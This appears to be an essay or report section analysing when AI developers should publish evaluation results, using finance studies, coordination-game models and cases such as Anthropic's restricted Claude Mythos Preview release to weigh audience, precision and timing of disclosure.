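Bank stress tests look more like dangerous-capability evaluations. A regulator uses confidential data to estimate how a bank's capital would hold up in an imagined recession, then publishes the result. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2017) examined trading in large US banks around the publication dates. Share prices moved unusually far, up or down, and trading volume rose, which suggests that the results told investors something new. The effect was larger for riskier and more indebted banks. The study found no evidence that disclosure had reduced private research on the banks.

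The stress-test evidence is the best counterexample to crowding out in a setting that resembles AI evaluation. One explanation is that a stress test gives analysts something to investigate, as a specific warning about permission checks might for the payroll firm. Another is that analysts sell research on every part of a bank's business, and the stress test replaces only a little of it. A small vendor that tests a model for a single purpose has less reason to continue once someone else publishes an answer. The regulator also tests many banks under one scenario and doesn't profit when investors buy their shares, whereas AI developers run most of the tests themselves and sell the models they test.

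Credit ratings show that a public assessment can carry information and also gain influence from its official status. In 1982 the rating agency Moody's split its broad grades into finer ones, though the borrowers had not changed. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that bonds rose in value if the new grade was better than investors had expected, and fell if it was worse. Moody's evidently knew something that investors had not learned from their own research.

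In 2003, US regulators recognised a fourth credit rating agency, DBRS, which let investors use its ratings to satisfy rules about which bonds they may hold. Investors could already read those ratings, so the information stayed the same. In *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?*, Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that borrowing costs still moved in the direction the DBRS ratings implied after recognition, by about 0.39 percentage points for each step on the rating scale.

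Something similar could happen if insurers or government buyers wrote a developer's risk rating into their contracts. Vendors would follow the rating more closely even if it became no more accurate. An observer could mistake this for a wish to match other vendors, when each vendor was only obeying the same rule. Neither ratings study measured whether investors did less research. Rating agencies can also check their grades against decades of defaults, but no comparable record exists for catastrophic misuse of AI.

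The clearest field evidence that people react to one another comes from loan records. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011), in *Public Information and Coordination*, studied a change to Argentina's credit registry that forced banks to share their negative assessments of borrowers. A bank learned nothing when its own assessment was published, but it still cut its lending because it expected other lenders to react. An earlier version of the study, as summarised by Cornand and Heinemann, found that publication led to more defaults, a permanent fall in borrowing, and fewer lenders per firm.

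This design separates matching from learning better than the other field studies do, because the bank responded to news that only the others were receiving. These lenders' choices were clearly complements. But a bank that is slow to leave a failing borrower may not get its money back, so lenders have an unusually strong reason to move together. A payroll vendor that keeps using Fable 5.1 after its rivals have stopped might pay more for audits and tools, but it would not be last in line for a limited amount of money.

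### How do deployers choose?

No published survey appears to have measured how many deployers read system cards, or how many test a model before giving it access to their systems. Anthropic's early-access customers did test, but a developer chooses which customers get early access and which of their comments to publish, so these customers can't be taken to represent deployers in general.

A congressional report from November 20, 2026 gives some indication of why companies choose the models they do. The Republican chairs of two US House committees examined American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The chairs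 named Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor as examples.

The chairs were also arguing for a policy. They consider the trend a security risk, and they want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while the US develops more open models of its own. Naming well-known companies makes the problem look urgent, whether or not those companies are typical. Three examples show that some companies have adopted the models, but not how common adoption is or how carefully most companies test first. The chairs' explanation that companies use these models because they are cheap and work well is still plausible, partly because it doesn't help the chairs' case.

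None of these reasons is a published safety result, which suggests that system cards may influence the choice of model less than the theory assumes. But companies may use safety results to rule models out and then choose among the rest on price. They may also consult the card later, when they decide how many passwords to give the agent. Morris and Shin's game is about this later decision, and the reasons for choosing a supplier are weak evidence of how companies make it.

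The reasons are also weak evidence about matching. Two companies that buy the same model because it is cheap will look as if they are copying each other even if neither cares what the other does. A model may be easy to adapt because of its design or because other users have built tools for it, and in the second case each new user makes the model more attractive to the next. A company could learn that a model performs well from its own trial, which would make its judgment independent, or from a public benchmark or a competitor, which would expose it to the same mistakes as everybody else.

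The chairs also warned that removing these models would take years once companies depend on them. If they are right, whether an evaluation is published before or after companies adopt a model matters as much as r. A company that has already built its product around Kimi K3.1 Pro can't respond much to an alarming evaluation, however accurate it is and whatever the company's competitors do.

### What would it take to measure r?

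None of this evidence identifies r for AI deployers. In the laboratory studies, the experimenters set r themselves. The Argentine study shows that lenders responded to one another, but it doesn't show how strongly AI deployers would. The other field studies don't separate the wish to match others from differences in accuracy, and the House chairs' examples concern a different choice.

Watching how closely deployers follow a system card wouldn't be enough to tell whether publishing it helps. Suppose payroll vendors give the card two-thirds of the weight and their own trials one-third. The equilibrium predicts these weights if r is 0.75 and the card is half as precise as a trial, in which case publication gains nothing. It also predicts them if vendors have no wish to match each other (r = 0) and the card is twice as precise as a trial, in which case publication cuts the mean squared error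 by two-thirds. The Lyon experiment adds a third possibility, that vendors misjudge how accurate the card is.

A survey experiment could separate these. A researcher would ask several hundred vendors how much they plan to let a model do, what level they think would be right if no other firm's choice mattered, and what level they expect other vendors to choose. The researcher would then tell half of the vendors, chosen at random, the true industry average and ask everyone again. Suppose that, compared with the rest, the vendors who were told the average raise their expectation of others by 2 levels and their own plans by 0.5, while their view of the right level stays the same. Then r is 0.5/2, or 0.25.

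News about other vendors might also change a vendor's view of the model, so the researcher has to ask separately what level the vendor thinks is right. If that estimate rises by 0.4 and the vendor's planned level rises by 0.8, the best-reply formula gives 0.8 = 0.4(1 − r) + 2r, and r is again 0.25. Without the extra question, the researcher would have estimated r at 0.4.

The survey would need to ask separately about permissions on internal systems and about products open to the public, since vendors may care about matching competitors in one and not the other. It would also record only plans, and a manager who promises to ignore competitors may end up following them when an auditor asks why the firm is different. Developers could check the answers against changes in the permissions that the same vendors grant.

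## Who should receive which results, and in what form?

A developer has to decide what to publish before anyone has measured r, but it doesn't have to publish the whole card or nothing. It can change who receives a result, how precise the result is, and how easily deployers can test the model themselves. Auditors and courts, in turn, can affect how much a deployer gains by matching other deployers.

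| Option | Quantity it mainly changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give full results to some deployers | Audience | The rest are worse off, and results leak |
| Act on the results without announcing them | The right level of use, θ | Safeguards block legitimate work, and outsiders can't check the decision |
| Publish error ranges instead of pass or fail | α | Harder to read |
| Report results by use case | α, and the audience for each result | More tests, or fewer questions in each |
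| Hold back provisional findings | α at the time of release | Late warnings |
| Supply test kits or pay for access | β | Money, and mistakes that every user of the kit shares |
| Require local testing | β | A burden on small firms |
| Let deployers share findings privately | β | Members leave the testing to each other |
| Judge firms on their own evidence, not on common practice | r | Each audit or court case takes longer |

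### Telling only some deployers

Cornand and Heinemann (2008), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, argue that public information should always be as precise as possible but should sometimes go to only part of the population. In their version of Morris and Shin's game, a share P of firms receives the card and the rest have only their trials. A recipient knows that many rivals haven't read the card, so it is a poorer guide to what they will do, and the recipient relies on it less. In the working-paper version, Cornand and Heinemann (2006) show that recipients weight the card as if the coordination weight were rP instead of r. The share that minimises the mean squared error is (α + β)/(3rβ), or 1 if that expression exceeds 1.

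With r at 0.75 and β at 1, the formulas give these results. The error with no card is 1.

| Precision of the card (α) | Best share of firms to tell | Average error at that share | Average error if everyone is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 50% | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 67% | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 89% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 5/4 or more | 100% | Same as telling everyone | 0.59 or less |

Even the card that does the most damage when every firm reads it helps the industry slightly when only half do, though only the recipients gain. With a card precision of 1/8, a recipient's expected loss, counting both accuracy and the contest with other firms, is 0.11. A firm without the card loses 0.36, compared with 0.25 if nobody had it. The excluded firm makes the same choice in both cases, but it does worse in the contest when others have the card. If the card leaks until more than three-quarters of firms have it,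 and they know how far it has spread, the industry does worse than with no card.

Harm to outsiders strengthens the case for giving results to fewer firms. If customers' losses double the weight on shared errors, the best share of firms to receive a card as precise as a trial falls from 89% to 47%.

Cornand and Heinemann expect few leaks, because a recipient that passes the card on gives up an advantage over its rivals. In their simulations, a recipient gains from a wider audience only if its own information is more precise than the card, it strongly wants to match other firms, and the two signals differ widely. Even then, it would do better to pass on a distorted version, so other firms would have reason to doubt what they heard. Payroll vendors probably leak more than this suggests, because auditors and large customers ask them to justify their decisions and their engineers change jobs.

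Recipients may also want a smaller audience than would be best. Cornand and Heinemann warn that when the public signal is more precise than private ones, banks close to a central bank might press it to tell too few people. A large software company with early access to a developer's results would have the same motive.

Competition can also put vendors' interests in conflict with their customers'. *On the Pettis Integral Approach to Large Population Games* (Miyashita and Ui, 2024) considers a sender who knows the state exactly and firms that know nothing. In the paper's class of games, an optimal policy is to tell some share of firms everything, possibly all or none of them, and tell the rest nothing. In one example, firms sell the same product, so each firm's output lowers the price for the others. If the price is fairly sensitive to output (γ = 2 in the paper's notation), industry profit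 is highest when half the firms learn the state of demand. Customers do best when every firm learns it, and so does society if profits and customers' gains count equally.

A developer could instead tell everyone but make the message ambiguous. In *Reducing Overreaction to Central Banks' Disclosures*, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2014) tested both this and restricting the audience in the laboratory. Each method reduced overreaction, though by less than the theory predicts. In the 2012 working-paper version, they favour ambiguity because a restricted audience is increasingly hard to maintain and raises problems of discrimination and fairness. But ambiguity seems risky for deployers, because people in the Lyon experiment gave a poor public hint far more weight than even the equilibrium predicts.

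### Acting on the results instead of announcing them

James and Lawler (2011), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, add to Morris and Shin's game a policymaker who can change the conditions everyone faces. A central bank does this with interest rates, and an AI developer can do it with safeguards. James and Lawler find that if the policymaker acts on its information in the best way, publishing that information lowers welfare whatever the values of α, β and r.

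The working paper, James and Lawler (2007), gives the rule. Suppose everyone initially plans a level of use of 5, and the developer's evidence is as precise as a trial. The developer's tests suggest that the right level is only 3. It doesn't publish the result, but adds enough safeguards to raise the right level by 1, half the shortfall. The payroll firm's trial of the original model suggested a level of 7, so the firm moves halfway from 5 to 7, which is 6. The two pieces of evidence average 5 and the safeguards add 1, so 6 is the best possible choice given both.

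The developer offsets only part of the shortfall, because if firms expected it to offset everything, they would ignore their own trials and the evidence from them would be lost. The best share to offset is α/(α + β), which gives a mean squared error of 1/(α + β), the same as if every firm had read the card and weighted it only by its precision. With a card precision of 1/8, the error is 0.89, lower than when the developer shows the card to only half the firms.

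Several of the model's assumptions fit AI developers badly. The model assumes that firms know the developer's rule for adjusting safeguards and trust the developer to follow it. It also assumes that adjusting safeguards has no drawbacks, but real filters block legitimate requests. James and Lawler note that this assumption is less plausible outside monetary policy, and that people always have other public information. The firm's trial also has to measure the AI model as it was before the adjustment, but the payroll firm tests the finished product, so its result already reflects the new safeguards. Finally, deployers notice when a developer tightens its filters or limits access, so these actions are partly announcements.

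Another kind of intervention would lower r. James and Lawler discuss work by Angeletos and Pavan on taxes that correct people's incentives to follow public information. With the right tax, better public or private information always helps. Auditors and courts might have a similar effect if they asked a vendor what its own tests had found, instead of comparing it with other vendors. If that lowered r from 0.75 to 0.5, a better card could no longer do harm in the beauty-contest model.

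### The Claude Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic combined publication with restricted access when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in the Mythos line, on April 7, 2026. It withheld the model from general sale because of its cyber capabilities and gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) described the model as able to find serious vulnerabilities and demonstrate that attackers could exploit them. Carvão's *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (2026) reports that Anthropic backed the programme with $100 million in usage credits, and that the arrangement departed from how companies had released earlier proprietary frontier models.

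Yet Anthropic published the system card the same day. The software developer Simon Willison linked to it in a post supporting the restriction, *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Willison noted that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every leading browser and operating system. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts that Anthropic sent the details of unpatched vulnerabilities privately to the people who could fix them. So the public learned what the model could do, the partners could use it, and only the makers of the affected software learned where the vulnerabilities were.

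The payroll firm couldn't use Mythos Preview, so the card didn't help it choose a level of use. But the card did give it a good reason to install security updates quickly, since attackers might soon have similar tools. The partners on Anthropic's Project Glasswing page (2026) included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Most were very large companies. But this selective access is easier to defend than the kind in Cornand and Heinemann's model, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, the payroll firm is safer even though it never saw the finding. Anthropic later replaced the single programme with three tiers of access that security teams can apply for.

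### Making published results more useful

Pass-or-fail verdicts discard information. If the measured quantity follows a bell curve, learning only whether it is above or below the middle leaves 36% of the variance that the exact figure would remove. A cut-off far from the middle usually gives readers even less information. A verdict can also move the whole market at once if vendors are waiting for one another to adopt. An error range gives deployers more information but doesn't guarantee good decisions. The participants in Lyon knew the exact range of each hint's error and still relied too much on the less accurate one.

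The Canadian AI Safety Institute, in guidance published by ISED, asks evaluators to say what kind of use a test represents. A test in which an ordinary user asks once differs greatly from one in which somebody rephrases a forbidden request hundreds of times. The payroll firm would care about the first kind for its engineers and the second for its public help window.

Reporting by use case can be worthwhile even if the developer has no money for extra questions. In the earlier illustration, a test of 400 general questions had a sampling variance of 3.5 and a mismatch with payroll work of 10 percentage points, for a total variance of 103.5. If the developer splits the 400 questions equally among ten industries, each gets 40 questions and the sampling variance rises to about 35. If questions closer to payroll work halve the mismatch to 5 points, the total variance falls to about 60, and the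 precision α rises by about 70%. Hospitals and payroll firms would also read different results, so a mistake in one would be less likely to mislead both.

Delaying publication makes sense when a finding will soon become much more precise. With r at 0.75, publishing a result with a precision of 0.2 is worse than publishing nothing, while publishing one with a precision of 0.6 is better, so a month of testing that made this difference would be worth the wait. But Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so after a long delay the result could arrive when the model has already been replaced. A provisional finding that a model leaks passwords shouldn't wait at all, because a deployer can protect itself by removing the passwords and loses little if the finding proves wrong.

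### Making private tests cheaper

When testing has a constant price c and there is no card, Colombo and Femminis's model gives a mean squared error of √c. Halving the price from 0.25 to 0.125 therefore cuts the error from 0.5 to about 0.35. A developer can lower the price by giving deployers free usage credits or software that sets up a sealed test environment. Credits worth $100 million, the amount Anthropic committed to Project Glasswing, would pay for 50,000 trials if each used $2,000 of computing. Deployers would need new credits for each new model and would still have to pay their own engineers.

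A kit should supply only the environment and the scoring software. Each vendor can then use its own old jobs and avoid copying the developer's mistakes.

A regulator or insurer could require a minimum amount of local testing. This would stop firms from dropping their trials when a card comes out, but not from relying too heavily on the card. The fixed costs would burden small vendors most, and a firm that tests only to satisfy a rule may choose easy jobs.

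Private sharing among deployers looks better. Suppose ten payroll vendors share trial results only with each other. In a market of thousands, their pooled result is still nearly private, and if their trials are independent, it is ten times as precise as one trial. But each member would prefer the others to run the trials. In the running example with no card, a firm on its own would run 800 jobs. Ten firms that share results without any agreement would run 800 in total, or 80 each. They save 90% of the testing cost but are no more accurate than before, and all ten now make the same mistakes. To gain accuracy, the group has to require a minimum contribution from each member.

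### Keeping details from attackers

Attackers can also read a published system card. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) study public advice in contests where an attacker gains exactly what a defender loses. In one example, two players each search one of two places for a treasure, and split it if both choose correctly. Without advice, each can expect half the treasure. A defender who alone learns the right place can expect three-quarters, but if both players learn it, each gets half. Mattsson and colleagues prove that in a broad class of such contests, public advice that always lets the defender find its best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker find the best attack. They also construct a game in which revealing part of the information helps only the defender.

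Their paper concerns advice from AI systems, not test reports, and it doesn't consider that defenders could act first. If a software company hears about a flaw before criminals do, it can repair the flaw, and publishing it later helps criminals much less. Security researchers call this coordinated vulnerability disclosure. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, proposed a similar system for AI capabilities that could be used for attack or defence. People who find such a capability would report it to a US government clearinghouse, which would pass important reports to agencies, AI companies and others who could respond, before the public learned of them. The proposal depends on a clear definition of what to report. Without one, companies may send too many reports to avoid liability, or hold reports back because they aren't sure the law protects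 them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* suggests how to divide the results of biology tests by audience. It reflects early thinking among the developers in this industry group.

| Tier | Who sees it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific field, outline of the methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis, main findings, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
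| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers, other developers and key vendors | Full descriptions of the threats considered, detailed methods and analysis, outline of any techniques used to strengthen the model for the test |
| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private datasets |

The tiers depend partly on the result. The forum suggests that a specific vulnerability could reach a wider audience after the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. It also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

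That last suggestion would make public reports least precise when the results are worst. This may be acceptable for biology, because a payroll firm that learns a model can help make a known pathogen can put stricter filters on its help window, and would have no use for the laboratory details. It would work badly for results about an agent's behaviour at work, because the firm needs to know which permission checks failed before it can test its own.

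ISED likewise separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. But its default is to be as open as possible. Another reason it gives for withholding some material is that published test questions can end up in later models' training data and raise their scores without making them more capable. ISED therefore suggests keeping part of each test set private, ideally with an impartial third party. Neither document treats ordinary deployers as a separate audience, although the forum lists deployers among those who may need to know about a specific vulnerability.

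### When a rival lab is reading

A warning about a dangerous model also reveals to other developers that someone has built it. Ding models a lab that can warn defenders about a capability and a rival lab that may respond by speeding up its own research. The analysis does not cover how deployers choose a level of use.

In Ding's numerical example, when a lab finds evidence of danger, there is a 70% chance that it has a technical lead worth trying to close. A rival that accelerates gains 10 if the lab is ahead and nothing if it isn't. Accelerating also lowers the rival's payoff by 3, or by 6 once a warning has confirmed the danger, because rushing is then riskier. After a warning, the rival therefore benefits from accelerating only if it thinks the lab is more than 60% likely to be ahead.

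The lab gains 4 from issuing a warning, partly because defenders make an accident less likely and partly because it receives an outside reward such as a subsidy. Preparing the warning reduces the lab's payoff by anything from 0 to 12, with every amount equally likely. If the rival accelerates, the lab loses 3 when it is ahead and 1 otherwise.

If the rival never accelerated, labs that were ahead would warn as often as the others, so a lab that warned would have a 70% chance of being ahead and the rival would want to accelerate. If the rival always accelerated, a lab that was ahead would warn only when preparation cost less than 1, while other labs would warn at any cost below 3. A lab that warned would then have a 44% chance of being ahead, and the rival would rather keep to its schedule. In equilibrium, the rival accelerates after 60.6% of warnings. A lab that warns then has a 60% chance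 of being ahead, which leaves the rival indifferent between accelerating and keeping to its schedule.

Each warning reduces the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and each acceleration raises it by 4, so warnings still help on balance. But if a larger subsidy raises the lab's gain from 4 to 7, the rival accelerates after every warning and the extra warnings increase risk. Without an outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce risk in the model, because a lab that cares only about preventing accidents wouldn't issue a warning that made them more likely.

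Ding then adds a confidential channel that the rival can't see. It reaches fewer defenders, so a report reduces the risk by 2 points instead of 3, and the lab gains 3.75 instead of 4. A lab that is ahead will accept the loss of 0.25 if it expects to lose more from a public warning, which happens once the chance that the rival accelerates exceeds 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If the rival accelerated more often than that, every lab with a lead would report confidentially, and the rival would be accelerating only in response to labs without one. The chance that the rival accelerates after a public warning therefore falls from 60.6% to 8.3%. The total reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. By Ding's formulas, a confidential channel alone would achieve 0.125, so public warnings still add to the reduction.

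These numbers are illustrative, and the Mythos Preview case fits the model only loosely. The lab in Ding's model reveals only the danger, whereas Anthropic also published benchmark results. A channel that includes Google and Microsoft also isn't hidden from rivals, since both develop AI models. OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own programme of restricted cyber access, but that programme had been running since February. Ding acknowledges that public records don't show that the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. There is better evidence that news of progress can change a rival's plans. OpenAI said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

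### The case for publishing to everyone

Most of these models take the evaluator's results as given, but publishing the results can improve them. ISED points out that other researchers can find flaws in a published evaluation and correct them. A developer that shares results only with chosen partners also chooses who can criticise them, and partners who value their access may criticise less. In the beauty contest, an error does the same damage whoever discovers it later, but in reality a public error is easier to correct before the next AI model comes out.

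Publication may also make the models themselves safer. A developer that expects to report a failed safeguard has a reason to repair it before release, which changes θ. The strength of this pressure is hard to gauge because developers rarely explain what they would have done if the results had stayed private. Voluntary publication is likely to under-represent the most advanced work, since in Ding's model labs with a valuable lead withhold their findings more often than others do. Ding suggests that an oversight body should compare public warnings with confidential evaluation records that labs must keep.

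Small deployers perhaps have the most to gain. Suppose existing public information has a precision of 0.05, the card adds 1/8, and r is 0.75. If every firm runs a trial with a precision of 1, publication raises the mean squared error from 1.25 to about 1.32. But if one firm in a hundred can't test at all, publication cuts that firm's error from 20 to under 6 and the average across all firms from 1.55 to 1.40. The firms that test also become very slightly more accurate, because they were already relying heavily on the older, less precise public information that the untested firm follows.
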